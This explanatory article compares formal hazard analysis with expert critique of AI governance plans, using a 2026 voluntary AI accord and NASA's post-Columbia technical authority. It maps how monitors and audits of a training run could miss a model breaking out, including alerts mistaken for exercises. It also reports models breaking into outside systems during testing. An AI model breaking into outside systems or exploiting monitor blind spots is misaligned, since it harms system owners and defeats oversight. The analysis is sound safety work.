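# Does Formal Hazard Analysis of AI Governance Plans Find More Than Expert Critique?

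## What are hazard analysis and expert critique, and what would count as added insight?

Hazard analysis is a fixed procedure for finding the ways a system could reach a harmful state, with each step written down. Engineers use it in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing, where an undiscovered flaw can kill people. Some researchers have now applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to the rules and institutions meant to keep those systems safe. The usual way to examine rules and institutions is expert critique, in which knowledgeable people read a plan and say what is wrong with it, without following a set procedure. Opinions differ on whether hazard analysis finds weaknesses that good readers miss or mainly puts familiar concerns into tables.

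### AI governance plans

An AI governance plan sets out who must do what to keep AI from causing harm, including who tests a system, who sees the results and who may stop a release. The best-known plans are safety frameworks, which are AI companies' published policies on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they trigger. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) read these frameworks much as an engineer reads the early description of a machine, looking for who has authority over what and which reports are supposed to come back. They also note that California's SB 53 now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework.

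The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a much shorter plan. It fills a single page, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports. The accord is voluntary and does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

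Much of an AI governance plan concerns emergencies, so its worst flaws may stay hidden until one occurs. A company may discover only then that nobody has the authority to halt a training run, or that the alarm goes to someone who has left. Examining the plan beforehand takes staff time, but it may let the company fix such flaws before an emergency.

### Three procedures

An invented case will illustrate what each procedure does. A company's internal safety team tests its models, an outside auditor tests them again and reports to a board committee, and the committee can order the company to withdraw a model.

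Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. The analyst lists each part, asks how it can fail, and traces the effects on the part itself, the level above it and the whole system. The classic instructions are the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers still use although the standard lapsed in 1998. They require a severity rating for every failure and a separate list of single failure points, items whose failure brings down the system because nothing backs them up. The results go in a table, where one row for the invented case would read "auditor; sends the report late; committee stays ignorant; dangerous model remains in use; severe". The 1980 standard excludes software and was written for equipment, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance notes that a similar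 form can document an operation, with columns for the operation, the deviation, the consequence and the correcting action. A governance plan is largely a set of operations, so the form fits. The Department of Defense also admitted in the standard's foreword that the greatest complaint about the analysis was how seldom it improved a design, mainly because it came too late or because analysts worked apart from the designers.

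A fault tree starts at the other end, with one bad outcome. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) has the analyst work backwards from this "top event" through AND and OR combinations of causes until the causes are basic enough to stop at. Let the top event D be "a dangerous model stays in use". Let A be "the internal team misses the danger", B "the auditor misses it too", and C "the auditor's report never reaches the committee". Then

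D = A AND (B OR C) = (A AND B) OR (A AND C).

The smallest sets of causes that suffice for the outcome, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are therefore {A, B} and {A, C}, so no single lapse is enough in this tree. Engineers can also use the sets to spot shared causes. NASA gives the example of a set made up of identical valves, where one manufacturing defect could disable all of them. Similarly, if the internal team and the auditor run the same test, one blind spot produces both A and B, and the second check adds little. The analysis produces a diagram and a list of these sets, to which engineers can attach probabilities where they have them.

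Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that the people concerned want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) next have the analyst map the control structure, which consists of the controllers, the directives they give and the feedback they receive. The analyst then asks how each directive could lead to a hazard if it is not given, is given when it does harm, comes too early, too late or out of order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. Each answer is an unsafe control action. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or how people could ignore a sound directive. The result is a list of unsafe control actions and scenarios, each labelled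 so that it can be traced back to a loss. In the invented case, "the committee orders withdrawal" raises a question about timing, and the answer may be that the committee meets quarterly and the harm takes a week. Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly enough to include regulation, the courts, insurance and workplace culture, so the method can be applied to governance plans.

Several other procedures are closely related. In a gap analysis, the analyst matches each requirement in a plan to a responsible party to find any that are assigned to nobody. Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) applies STPA's reasoning to an early description of a system and checks whether each loop of directives and feedback is complete. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) examines how normal variations in everyday work can combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues used STECA, STPA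 and FRAM side by side.

### Harm when nothing fails

FMEA and fault trees are both searches for something that breaks. NASA describes fault trees, and the forward-stepping methods that include FMEA, as failure-based. Leveson and Thomas object that many accidents involve no broken part. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. The sensors on the landing legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded, which was expected, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Another example involves car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Every part worked as its designers intended, but the ferries' movement disabled the cars,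 and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Governance plans can go wrong in the same way, even when every party does its duty. Suppose the auditor in the invented case reports on time every quarter, the committee reads every report on the day it arrives, and the company releases a new model every month. Most models will then reach the public before anyone outside the company has looked at them. An FMEA of the three parties could easily show no problem. Carlucci and colleagues gave this kind of reason for not using fault trees, FMEA and several similar methods in their own work. They argued that harm can arise from the way parts interact, and that a slow loss of control may have no identifiable triggering event.

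The division isn't strict, though. NASA allows fault trees to include human errors, software errors and "any other pertinent events", so an attentive analyst could add "audit comes after release". The difference is that STPA requires the analyst to ask about timing at every directive, whereas an analyst drawing a fault tree has to think of it unprompted.

### What experts do without a procedure

Expert critique is usually an article or a memo. In a column with a headline about the accord's "giant loophole", Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. She runs an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she knows the trade and also has an interest in the answer. Such critiques usually contain the few points the writer thinks matter most. Readers seldom learn which other parts of the plan the writer found sound and which the writer did not examine.

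Experts also talk to each other and to the people who write plans. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observes that some AI companies' frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussion and forecasting as ways of identifying dangers, but that none describes a systematic method. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a larger meeting for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and governance. It covered AI risk modelling in general rather than any one plan, and they combined the discussion with their own later analysis to produce an ordered list of open questions. Interviews serve a similar purpose, and people sometimes say in private what they would not say in a meeting.

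A scenario exercise is a workshop or tabletop game in which participants act out how events might unfold under a plan. The organisers assign roles, such as chief executive, regulator and foreign minister, then announce an event and let the players respond. The findings come from what the players do, including things none of them would have predicted from reading the plan alone.

All of these activities have some structure, and every hazard analysis involves some judgement. A critic may work through a checklist, and the organisers of a game may choose its events from a systematic list. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want experts to give their judgements through a structured process with calibration rather than as loose impressions, though the result is still expert opinion. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative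 AI* (2025) takes inspiration from only the first two steps of STPA and describes its analysis as less structured than a full application. Even a full application depends on the analysts' choices, and Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. A comparison between hazard analysis and expert critique therefore means little without knowing how much procedure each side followed and how much expertise each had.

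### Three kinds of gain

People who recommend hazard analysis tend to promise several benefits at once. Mylius, for instance, examined whether STPA could make safety work on AI broader in scope, easier to trace and more robust. He concludes that the method can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and he presents this as a gain in robustness. The wider debate involves at least three different gains. Each needs different evidence, and a method could deliver any one of them without the others.

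The most attractive gain is a new finding, a weakness that nobody had raised before. Findings can be checked against criticism of the plan published before the analysis, but critics publish only part of what they notice. A better test is to give a separate group of experts the same documents and a similar number of hours, without showing them the analysts' results. Judges who do not know which group produced which finding then decide which findings match. It also matters to whom a finding is new, since a gap that surprises outside researchers may already be known inside the company. The weakness must also be real, as confirmed by someone who knows the institution or by later events. An analyst working from public documents can easily conclude that a company lacks an official whom it has simply never mentioned.

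Another gain is completeness within a defined scope, meaning the analysts can show that they examined everything they set out to examine. Hazard analysis looks well suited to this. If a plan contains ten directives and an analyst using STPA asks four questions about each, a reader can check whether all forty questions have answers, including those where the analyst found no hazard. Showing completeness requires the full grid of answers, an explanation for each empty cell, and an independent check that the ten directives are all the directives in the plan. The grid does not show coverage, the share of a plan's real weaknesses that a method finds. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but that claim covers only the types. An analyst can still draw the wrong control structure or miss a circumstance in which a directive becomes dangerous. NASA likewise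 states that the faults in a fault tree are not exhaustive. Measuring coverage requires a plan whose weaknesses are known independently, either because experimenters planted them or because they have come to light over time.

The remaining gain is a record that others can check. When every unsafe control action is linked to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, a reader who disagrees can find the step where the disagreement begins. Carlucci and colleagues claim only that their methods make the analyst's judgements open to audit, without removing those judgements. Agreement between analysts, meaning how far separate people or teams using the same method on the same system produce the same findings, is a separate matter, since two teams can leave clear records of quite different analyses. The existence of the tables does not show that anyone can use them. To test the record's value, one would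 give it to people who took no part in the work and see whether they catch errors, or update the analysis after the plan changes, better than people who have only an expert's memo.

A longer list of findings does not by itself show any of this. The number of entries depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the system. If the analyst splits each of the ten directives into three narrower ones, the forty questions become 120, though the plan has not changed. One weakness may also fill several rows. Slow audits, for example, might appear as a late report, a late order and missing feedback, where a critic would have written one sentence. Some entries will be trivial, and others will repeat common criticisms of the plan.

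### The two positions

Advocates of hazard analysis hold that the procedure finds more. Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons with older engineering methods, STPA found everything the older methods found and much more, in less time and for less money. Mylius applies the argument to AI companies, which he thinks cannot be highly certain that they have missed no significant risk unless they use a systematic method. The idea is that experts look where they have learned to look, while a procedure makes someone examine the routine duties that nobody worries about.

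Sceptics reply that the procedure mostly arranges what the analyst already knew. NASA itself says that a fault tree includes only the faults the analyst judges realistic, and in STPA the analyst also draws the control structure. Jackson and colleagues, who want better models of AI risk and do not oppose formal methods, point out that classical risk assessment assumes one can largely specify the ways of failing in advance, which fits open-ended AI systems poorly. Governance can also fail in its own ways, as when a company keeps to the letter of its plan while its managers lose interest in the purpose, and an experienced critic may see that sooner than an analyst with a worksheet. These sceptics think experts would do better to spend the hours reading and arguing. They can still grant that the worksheet leaves a better record, because they mainly dispute whether it contains anything new.

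## How is a hazard analysis of an AI governance plan carried out?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has 308 words, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, so it is short enough to analyse in full. The author made the analysis below to illustrate the methods, after reading published criticism of the accord. It is not evidence on whether hazard analysis finds more than expert critique, because an analyst who has read the critics cannot tell which findings came from the procedure.

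### The text and the December deadlines

The accord is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and most of its wording appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. A hazard analysis depends on that wording, especially a few phrases in the four layers. Companies monitor the "alignment" of their models (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and keep models from entering technical systems "in unintended ways". The internal team and the external auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended". The internal team also ensures that "any issues are remediated", a duty it shares with the board committee. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the signatories accept that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law.

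The accord designates no agency to supervise compliance and includes no penalties or government certification, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The closest thing to a federal overseer is the interagency Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days after the signing. Crowell & Moring describe its job as coordinating federal policy and reporting within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, which falls well short of inspecting companies.

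The administration and the companies have since added some dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed. By 31 December, the companies will form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

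### What the critics had already said

Many critics started with the accord's lack of force. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* was written by someone who had negotiated agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The article objects that the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and that nobody could ever prove a breach of such wording. The word "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings. The criticism is slightly harsh, since the accord's closing sentence describes the companies as "committed" to the controls and audits.

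That commitment may have legal consequences. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, says the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, which he considers the main means of enforcement. He also thinks the companies have their own reasons to comply, because people will use AI more readily if they trust the firms that make it.

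Others criticised the accord's vagueness. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objects in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that companies may define safety on their own terms and face no stated consequences for a breach. The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky adds that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. National Law Review notes that the signatories did not choose the auditors or settle what they must test.

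Critics also asked where the audit results would go. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies need not publish them. Congressman Ro Khanna, in The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, welcomes outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. These criticisms also include Desai's question about who audits the auditors.

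Some critics focused on what companies would keep doing under the accord. The psychologist Gary Marcus, also in Nautilus, noted that it contains nothing about pacing the development of new models, which Anthropic's chief executive and others had called for in mid-September. The former negotiator said the companies still have the same commercial incentives to keep testing powerful models. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, argued that layered early-warning systems had already failed by the companies' own accounting, and that nearly all the recent incidents came to light after the fact. AI Central complained that the companies already run all four layers, so a law on the same pattern would mainly burden their smaller competitors.

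At least one response to the accord was more favorable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways but lists questions it leaves unanswered.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

An analyst using STPA begins with the losses. Leveson and Thomas want these to come from the people with a stake in the system, and to omit particular parts or causes such as "human error". The accord has no list of losses, so the analyst has to infer one from the dangers it mentions and the confidence it promises to the public:

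- Loss 1: people die or suffer injury.
- Loss 2: outside organisations lose data, money or the use of their computers.
- Loss 3: customers and the public lose good reason to trust the technology.

A company's finance director would probably add lost revenue to the list above. Leaving it out affects later answers, because a needless halt to training counts as harmful only if lost revenue is on the list.

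Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise no more than seven to ten, each with a note of the losses it can lead to. They warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it hides what is actually wrong. Three hazards will do for the accord:

- Hazard 1: a company has in use a model that gives substantial help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack (losses 1, 2 and 3).
- Hazard 2: a company's model operates on outside computers that it has no permission to enter (losses 1, 2 and 3).
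- Hazard 3: a company's public account of its controls is false (loss 3).

The rest of the example follows the second hazard because it has already occurred. PYMNTS reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026, and that some of the targeted organisations never noticed.

The analyst then turns the hazard into constraints. The first reverses the hazard by requiring that a company's models not operate on outside computers without permission. The second applies if prevention fails, and requires the company to detect the intrusion, stop it and limit the damage. The accord covers prevention and detection reasonably well, at least in outline. On stopping an intrusion, it has only the word "remediated" and a general expectation that companies will resolve issues "promptly", which appears in the opening passage quoted in The Western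 Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Limiting the damage would surely include warning the owner of the computers, which the accord does not require.

### The control structure in words

A control structure is usually drawn as a diagram, with directives running down the page and feedback running up. Here the training run is at the bottom. Above it are the teams that operate the controls, which restrict what the model can reach and receive monitoring data. Above them is the internal team that makes sure the controls work, and at the top is the board committee. The auditor stands to one side, examining the controls and reporting to the committee, but cannot direct anyone.

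The diagram has few lines outside the company. The president signed the accord but took on no task under it, although the December meeting suggests that officials will now hear something about progress. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its promise, but because the companies need not publish their audit results, it would have to investigate to find out. AI Central reports that the FTC was already planning formal demands and compelled testimony in a wider investigation of AI companies. No line runs directly to customers and the public, even though their confidence is one of the accord's stated aims.

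The middle of the diagram is also incomplete. Somebody runs the training and presumably answers to a chief executive, but the accord mentions neither. The committee has to ensure that someone fixes problems, yet no line leads from it to anyone who could fix them. The analyst has to add the missing people to continue, so this example assumes a training director who can halt a run and a chief executive who can overrule the director. A real company may have settled all this in its safety framework or internal rules, but an analyst who has only the accord cannot tell.

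Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the diagram can itself expose flaws, and each of their three examples has a counterpart here. The FTC has authority but lacks the feedback it needs. The auditor has information without any authority to act on it. The internal team and the board committee both have to ensure repairs, and nothing settles whose view prevails if they disagree about whether a problem is fixed. Leveson and Thomas also warn that a line in the diagram means only that a channel exists, not that commands sent through it will be obeyed.

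Drawing the lines also requires the analyst to check the text. Sanger writes that the companies promised to bring outside experts into their development work and let them speak up about problems, and Mehta also describes an independent evaluator inside the companies. In the published wording, each company should "partner with" an external auditor or evaluator, which does not guarantee that person a place inside the company or a right to report problems. The difference may be because the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised embedded evaluators in September. An analyst working only from these two accounts would have drawn a line that the document does not support.

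### Requirements and their owners

For the gap analysis, the analyst goes through the accord sentence by sentence and writes a name beside each requirement, or "nobody", as in two of the entries below.

| Requirement or aim in the accord | Who has the duty | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor models in training and in use | The teams that operate the controls | What counts as "robust", and which result calls for action |
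| Keep models out of systems they should not enter | The same teams | Who acts after a break-in |
| Check that the controls work | The internal team and the external auditor | What standard to check against, and how often |
| Repair whatever the checks uncover | Nobody; the internal team and the board committee each "ensure" it | Who does the work, and by when |
| Oversee the arrangement and receive reports | The board committee | How often it meets after the first time |
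| Develop shared standards | The six companies together | Who calls the meetings, and what happens if the companies disagree |
| Give customers and the public confidence | Nobody | How they would learn the results |

The entry on repairs is easy to overlook. Two parties are responsible for the same outcome, but neither has the job of producing it. The overlap looks like extra safety, but each party may reasonably assume that the other is following up.

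The internal team and the auditor both check whether the controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed passes both checks. The December statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which might widen the auditor's job, but the phrase is too brief to be sure. The auditors should be in place by the end of December and the minimum standards only by the end of January, so an auditor could spend a month with no agreed standard to audit against. The board committee could also hold its first review before the standards exist, since the two share a deadline.

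A gap analysis covers only the requirements in the plan, so the table has no row for a requirement that the drafters never wrote, such as halting a training run or warning the owner of a computer. Those two requirements came from the constraints, which the analyst derived from the hazard without looking at the plan.

### Four questions about halting a run

The order to examine is "the training director halts the training run". This order can be right or harmful depending on the circumstances, so each answer has to include them. Every answer assumes that a model in training has gained access to outside computers without permission.

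- **Not given.** The director does not halt the run, and the model goes on operating on the outside computers.
- **Given when it does harm.** The director shuts everything down at once, including the monitoring, while programs that the model has planted outside are still running. The company loses its best means of tracing them.
- **Given at the wrong time.** The director halts the run days after the first alert, once the board committee has met and discussed it.
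- **Stopped too soon.** The director halts the run but resumes it before anyone has found out how the model got out.

This list omits halts that come too early or last too long. Neither leads to the hazard, so the analyst records "no hazard" for both, with the reason. If lost revenue counted as a loss, the analyst would need to re-examine both.

Each unsafe control action then becomes a requirement. Leveson and Thomas leave the number open in some of theirs, such as a rule that an aircraft must slow down within "TBD seconds" of landing. Here, the analyst can require the company to halt a run within TBD hours of learning about unauthorised access, to keep monitoring while the run is stopped, and not to resume until the internal team has confirmed the repair. The accord's nearest equivalent to all three requirements is the word "promptly". Choosing the number of hours requires knowing how fast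 a model can do damage, which the procedure does not supply.

### Two causal scenarios

The last step in STPA is to describe scenarios in which unsafe control actions could occur. Leveson and Thomas call a controller's beliefs about the situation its "process model", and many scenarios depend on one of these beliefs being outdated or mistaken.

In the first scenario, such a belief keeps the director from halting the run. The company trains the model partly on cyber exercises, in which the model attacks practice machines. The network monitor records a connection to an unfamiliar computer and raises an alert. The staff on duty have seen hundreds of similar alerts during exercises, so they mark this one as expected, and the director never hears of it. Later the internal team tests the monitor and finds that it raises alerts as it should, and the auditor finds the same. The board committee receives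 two favourable reports while the model is still operating on a computer outside the company. Nobody has neglected a duty that the accord assigns. The remedy is an alert that shows whether the target is a practice machine, and a rule about who must see it.

In the second scenario, an order goes out but has no effect. This time the director and the board committee both hear of the break-in, and the committee tells the chief executive to have the problem remediated. A release date is close, so the chief executive decides that changing the network filter is enough, and training continues. The internal team tests the new filter, finds that it works and closes the issue. The model still has whatever tendency led it to break out, and it may find another way. The committee learns this at its next meeting, if at all. The order failed because the committee took "remediated" to mean "stop the run",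 while the chief executive took it to mean "adjust the filter".

The procedure raised the question of how an order might have no effect, but the release date came from the former negotiator's remark about commercial incentives. An analyst who knew nothing about the business might have written about a lost email instead.

### The same hazard in an FMEA

For an FMEA, the analyst leaves the directives aside and lists the parts. Three rows are enough to see how it goes.

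| Part | How it fails | Immediate effect | Effect on the company's response | Effect outside | Severity | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitor | Misses a connection to an outside computer | No alert | The director has no reason to halt the run | The break-in continues | Critical | None inside the company during the run |
| Training director | Does not act on an alert | The run continues | The issue stays open | The break-in continues | Critical | Board committee, at its next meeting |
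| External auditor | Overlooks a blind spot in the monitor | A favourable report | The committee leaves the monitor as it is | None until a model uses the blind spot | Marginal by itself | The internal team's checks |

The backup column is the most useful one here. The internal team and the auditor check the monitor from time to time, but neither watches the run, so the monitor has no backup during a break-in. It therefore goes on the list of single failure points, even though the accord's four layers suggest that three others stand behind any one that fails. This finding is fairly practical, since a company could install a second monitor of a different make.

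The other rows fit the method less well. The training director has a backup on paper, so the director does not count as a single failure point, yet the backup may arrive weeks late. The analyst can write "at its next meeting" in the cell, but the classification depends only on whether a backup exists. The severity of the auditor's mistake is also hard to rate, because it harms nobody by itself and becomes serious only if the internal team makes the same mistake and a model happens to exploit the blind spot. FMEA examines one failure at a time, so it misses such combinations.

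The first causal scenario does not fit naturally in the table, because the monitor raised its alert and both checkers did their work. An analyst could add the row "duty staff misread the alert", but that would leave out the reason for the mistake, which is that the exercises had taught the staff to expect such alerts. The missing power to halt a run would not have come up either. The training director has a row only because the analyst had already added that person to the control structure. A list of the parts named in the accord would have left out the director and gone straight from the monitor to the internal team.

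### The same hazard as a fault tree

A fault tree needs a precise outcome at the top. Here it is T, "training continues after the model has broken into an outside computer". Working backwards, the analyst finds that the break-in must have occurred and that either the director does not know about it, or the director knows and nobody stops the run. The director might not know because the monitor is faulty or because staff misread the alert, and in both cases the owner of the outside computer has not warned the company either. The basic causes are:

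- E: the model breaks into an outside computer.
- F: the monitor has a fault and raises no alert.
- I: the internal team has overlooked the fault.
- X: the external auditor has overlooked it too.
- J: staff take a genuine alert for part of an exercise.
- B: the owner of the outside computer does not warn the company.
- D: the director knows and lets the run continue.
- C: nobody above the director stops it in time.

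Put together, they give

T = E AND [(F AND I AND X AND B) OR (J AND B) OR (D AND C)].

The minimal cut sets are therefore {E, F, I, X, B}, {E, J, B} and {E, D, C}. The tree is somewhat simplified. For instance, it assumes that an outside warning would always reach the director.

The sets differ in length. The internal team and the auditor appear only in the set that begins with a faulty monitor, where they raise the number of things that must go wrong from three to five. They do nothing about the misread alert or the reluctant director, so a company could double its spending on audits of the monitor without changing either of those sets. Neither the STPA steps nor the FMEA rows showed this as clearly.

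The analyst should next look for causes that several events share. If the director and the chief executive both want to meet the same release date, for example, that pressure produces both D and C, and the last set is in effect reduced to the break-in and the deadline. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could also quietly drop its commitment. That one decision would remove both the internal team's checks and the auditor's, causing both I and X.

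The tree has no probabilities. Nobody has a usable record of how often directors overrule alarms at AI companies, and Leveson and Thomas object to such figures on principle. Calculating probabilities assumes that failures occur at random, and they argue that software and people don't fail at random.

Some problems don't fit well in the tree. It represents gradual change poorly, such as a committee that reads clean reports for a year and then agrees to less frequent audits. Resuming a run too soon would need a separate tree with a different outcome at the top. The lack of published results has no branch because it does not lead to the outcome at the top of this tree.

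### Which findings the critics already had

The table below matches the main findings with the published criticism. "None found" means only that the criticism gathered above doesn't include the point. Critics may still have noticed it, since they seldom publish everything they notice.

| Finding | Where it came up | Already raised by critics? |
|---|---|---|
| No authority above the company can compel it to comply | Control structure | Yes: Homeland Security News Wire, PYMNTS |
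| Companies need not share audit results outside | Control structure, gap analysis | Yes: PYMNTS, and Khanna in The News International |
| "Robust" and "as intended" have no agreed standard | Gap analysis | Yes: Jarovsky and Weatherall in Nautilus, National Law Review |
| Nobody has a stated power to halt a run | Constraints, control structure | Partly: Marcus noted the silence on pacing |
| Nobody has a duty to warn the owner of a computer | Constraints | Partly: PYMNTS reported that some targets never noticed |
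| The checks guard against a faulty monitor and little else | FMEA, fault tree | Partly: Sanger argued that layered warnings had failed |
| Two parties ensure repairs and neither carries them out | Gap analysis | None found |
| A real break-in passes for an exercise while every check succeeds | Causal scenario | None found |
| Auditors may start before there are standards | Gap analysis | None found; the dates are newer than the criticism |

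The critics had already made the largest findings. The accord's main weaknesses, its lack of enforcement and of published results, are obvious without a worksheet. The three findings with no match in the critiques are smaller and more specific. They concern the handover between one duty and the next, and a company could fix each of them with an afternoon of drafting. They are also the least certain, since a company's internal rules may already cover them.

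The critics raised concerns that appear nowhere in the analysis. AI Central worried that the accord would favour large companies, but competition was not on the list of losses, so no hazard led to it. An analyst who had listed it would have been acting on the critic's insight. Marcus's point about pacing fits the analysis only in part. STPA can handle a directive to halt one run at one company, but he was concerned with the whole industry's speed, and the control structure contained a single company. To include the race between companies, the analyst would have to redraw the system boundary and redo the analysis from the hazards onward.

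## What happened when both were applied to the same institution?

A 2005 comparison avoids the main weakness of the accord example, whose author had already read the critics. NASA wanted to know the weaknesses of a safety authority it had just created. Its own experts listed about 100 risks, drawn from interviews and meetings. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) carried out a hazard analysis of the same authority without seeing NASA's results and listed about 250 risks, which by the group's own account included everything on NASA's list.

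### The Independent Technical Authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The accident investigation board found that one of the causes was organisational. The shuttle's safety staff depended on the programme whose decisions they were supposed to question, including for their funding. The board recommended a separate authority to control technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to depart from a requirement. SpaceNews reported that NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called this one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations when he chose retired rear admiral Walter Cantrell to help set up the authority.

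The Independent Technical Authority was a network of people with no department of its own. NASA's chief engineer held the authority and delegated parts of it to individually named experts called "warrant holders". Some warrants covered a system, such as the shuttle's orbiter, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. Warrant holders set technical requirements and decided on waivers. They did not report to a programme manager, and their funding came from a general pool at headquarters. On human safety they had as much authority as the programme managers, and headquarters settled disagreements. Like many AI governance plans, the authority at first existed mainly as a document about who could approve or refuse what.

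### How the two groups worked

NASA's plan made the chief engineer responsible for assessing the authority's risks from time to time. Specialists in risk analysis interviewed the people concerned and met to identify and discuss risks, so that they could decide what an upcoming review of the authority should cover. This was well-organised expert critique, but it had no fixed procedure for finding risks.

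The MIT group, led by Nancy Leveson, also worked for NASA. *Modeling, analyzing, and engineering safety culture* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2005) describes the work as an assessment for the chief engineer. The group based its method on Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), the accident model behind STPA. STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control, which can occur in an organisation as well as in a machine. The group believed that managers had relaxed safeguards for years before both shuttle disasters because of schedule and budget pressure. Because nothing went badly wrong for a while, the managers grew more confident as the danger increased.

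*Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) describes the steps of the analysis. The analysts started from a single hazard, "poor engineering and management decision-making leading to an accident", and derived four broad requirements from it, which they divided into eighteen detailed ones. For example, safety decisions had to be independent of cost and schedule. They then mapped the control structure, with each party's responsibilities and the feedback it needed. They matched the requirements to the parties in a gap analysis and applied STPA to the parties' responsibilities.

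The matching was fairly laborious. The requirement for up-to-date safety standards alone involved five parties. The chief engineer was in charge, but the discipline warrant holders, their local agents, a standards programme and the headquarters safety office shared the work.

### What the MIT analysis found

One of the eighteen requirements called for a way to complain about the safety arrangements themselves. Under NASA's plan, engineers took safety concerns to the warrant holders but had nowhere to take concerns about a warrant holder. A warrant holder who gave in to schedule pressure would therefore have controlled the channel for reporting it.

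The mapping could expose this gap only because the MIT analysts had themselves already written down that such a channel should exist. As with the accord, starting from a hazard exposed the planners' omissions, though the MIT group could not catch its own omissions.

The MIT group's gap analysis also found that NASA's new plan, written in response to the Columbia report, still made nobody responsible for training engineers and managers to use hazard analyses in their decisions. The general concern about training was already known, since the Columbia investigators had observed that NASA put managers into their posts without standard training, and a conference paper the following year had noted that programme managers did not have to take a course in system safety.

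Other duties belonged to more than one group. The headquarters safety office kept some technical standards, such as those for spacecraft that carry people, and the new authority took over others, with no clear line between them. The two offices might write conflicting standards, or each might leave a standard to the other. The accord has a similar flaw because it requires both the internal team and the board committee to "ensure" repairs.

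For the STPA step, the analysts adapted the four types of unsafe control action to an organisation that makes decisions. The authority could approve something unsafe, refuse something safe, take too long, or decide well and have no effect. They then applied these types to each duty. The chief engineer's duty to maintain technical standards produced four entries:

- Nobody writes the standards.
- The standards are inadequate.
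- Outside pressure weakens the standards over time.
- The standards stay the same while conditions change.

Entries like these are nearly automatic, and most experienced managers could probably have supplied them. An entry about waivers is more useful. If warrant holders take too long over their reviews, engineers may start to work around them, and the authority could lose influence even if its reviews are careful.

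Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, considered most of the 250 risks important and hard to dismiss. They sorted the risks into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and matters that ordinary processes could handle. Support for the authority within NASA was an immediate concern. Finding good successors to the first warrant holders was a longer-term one, because it would depend partly on how the first holders fared.

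### 250 risks against 100

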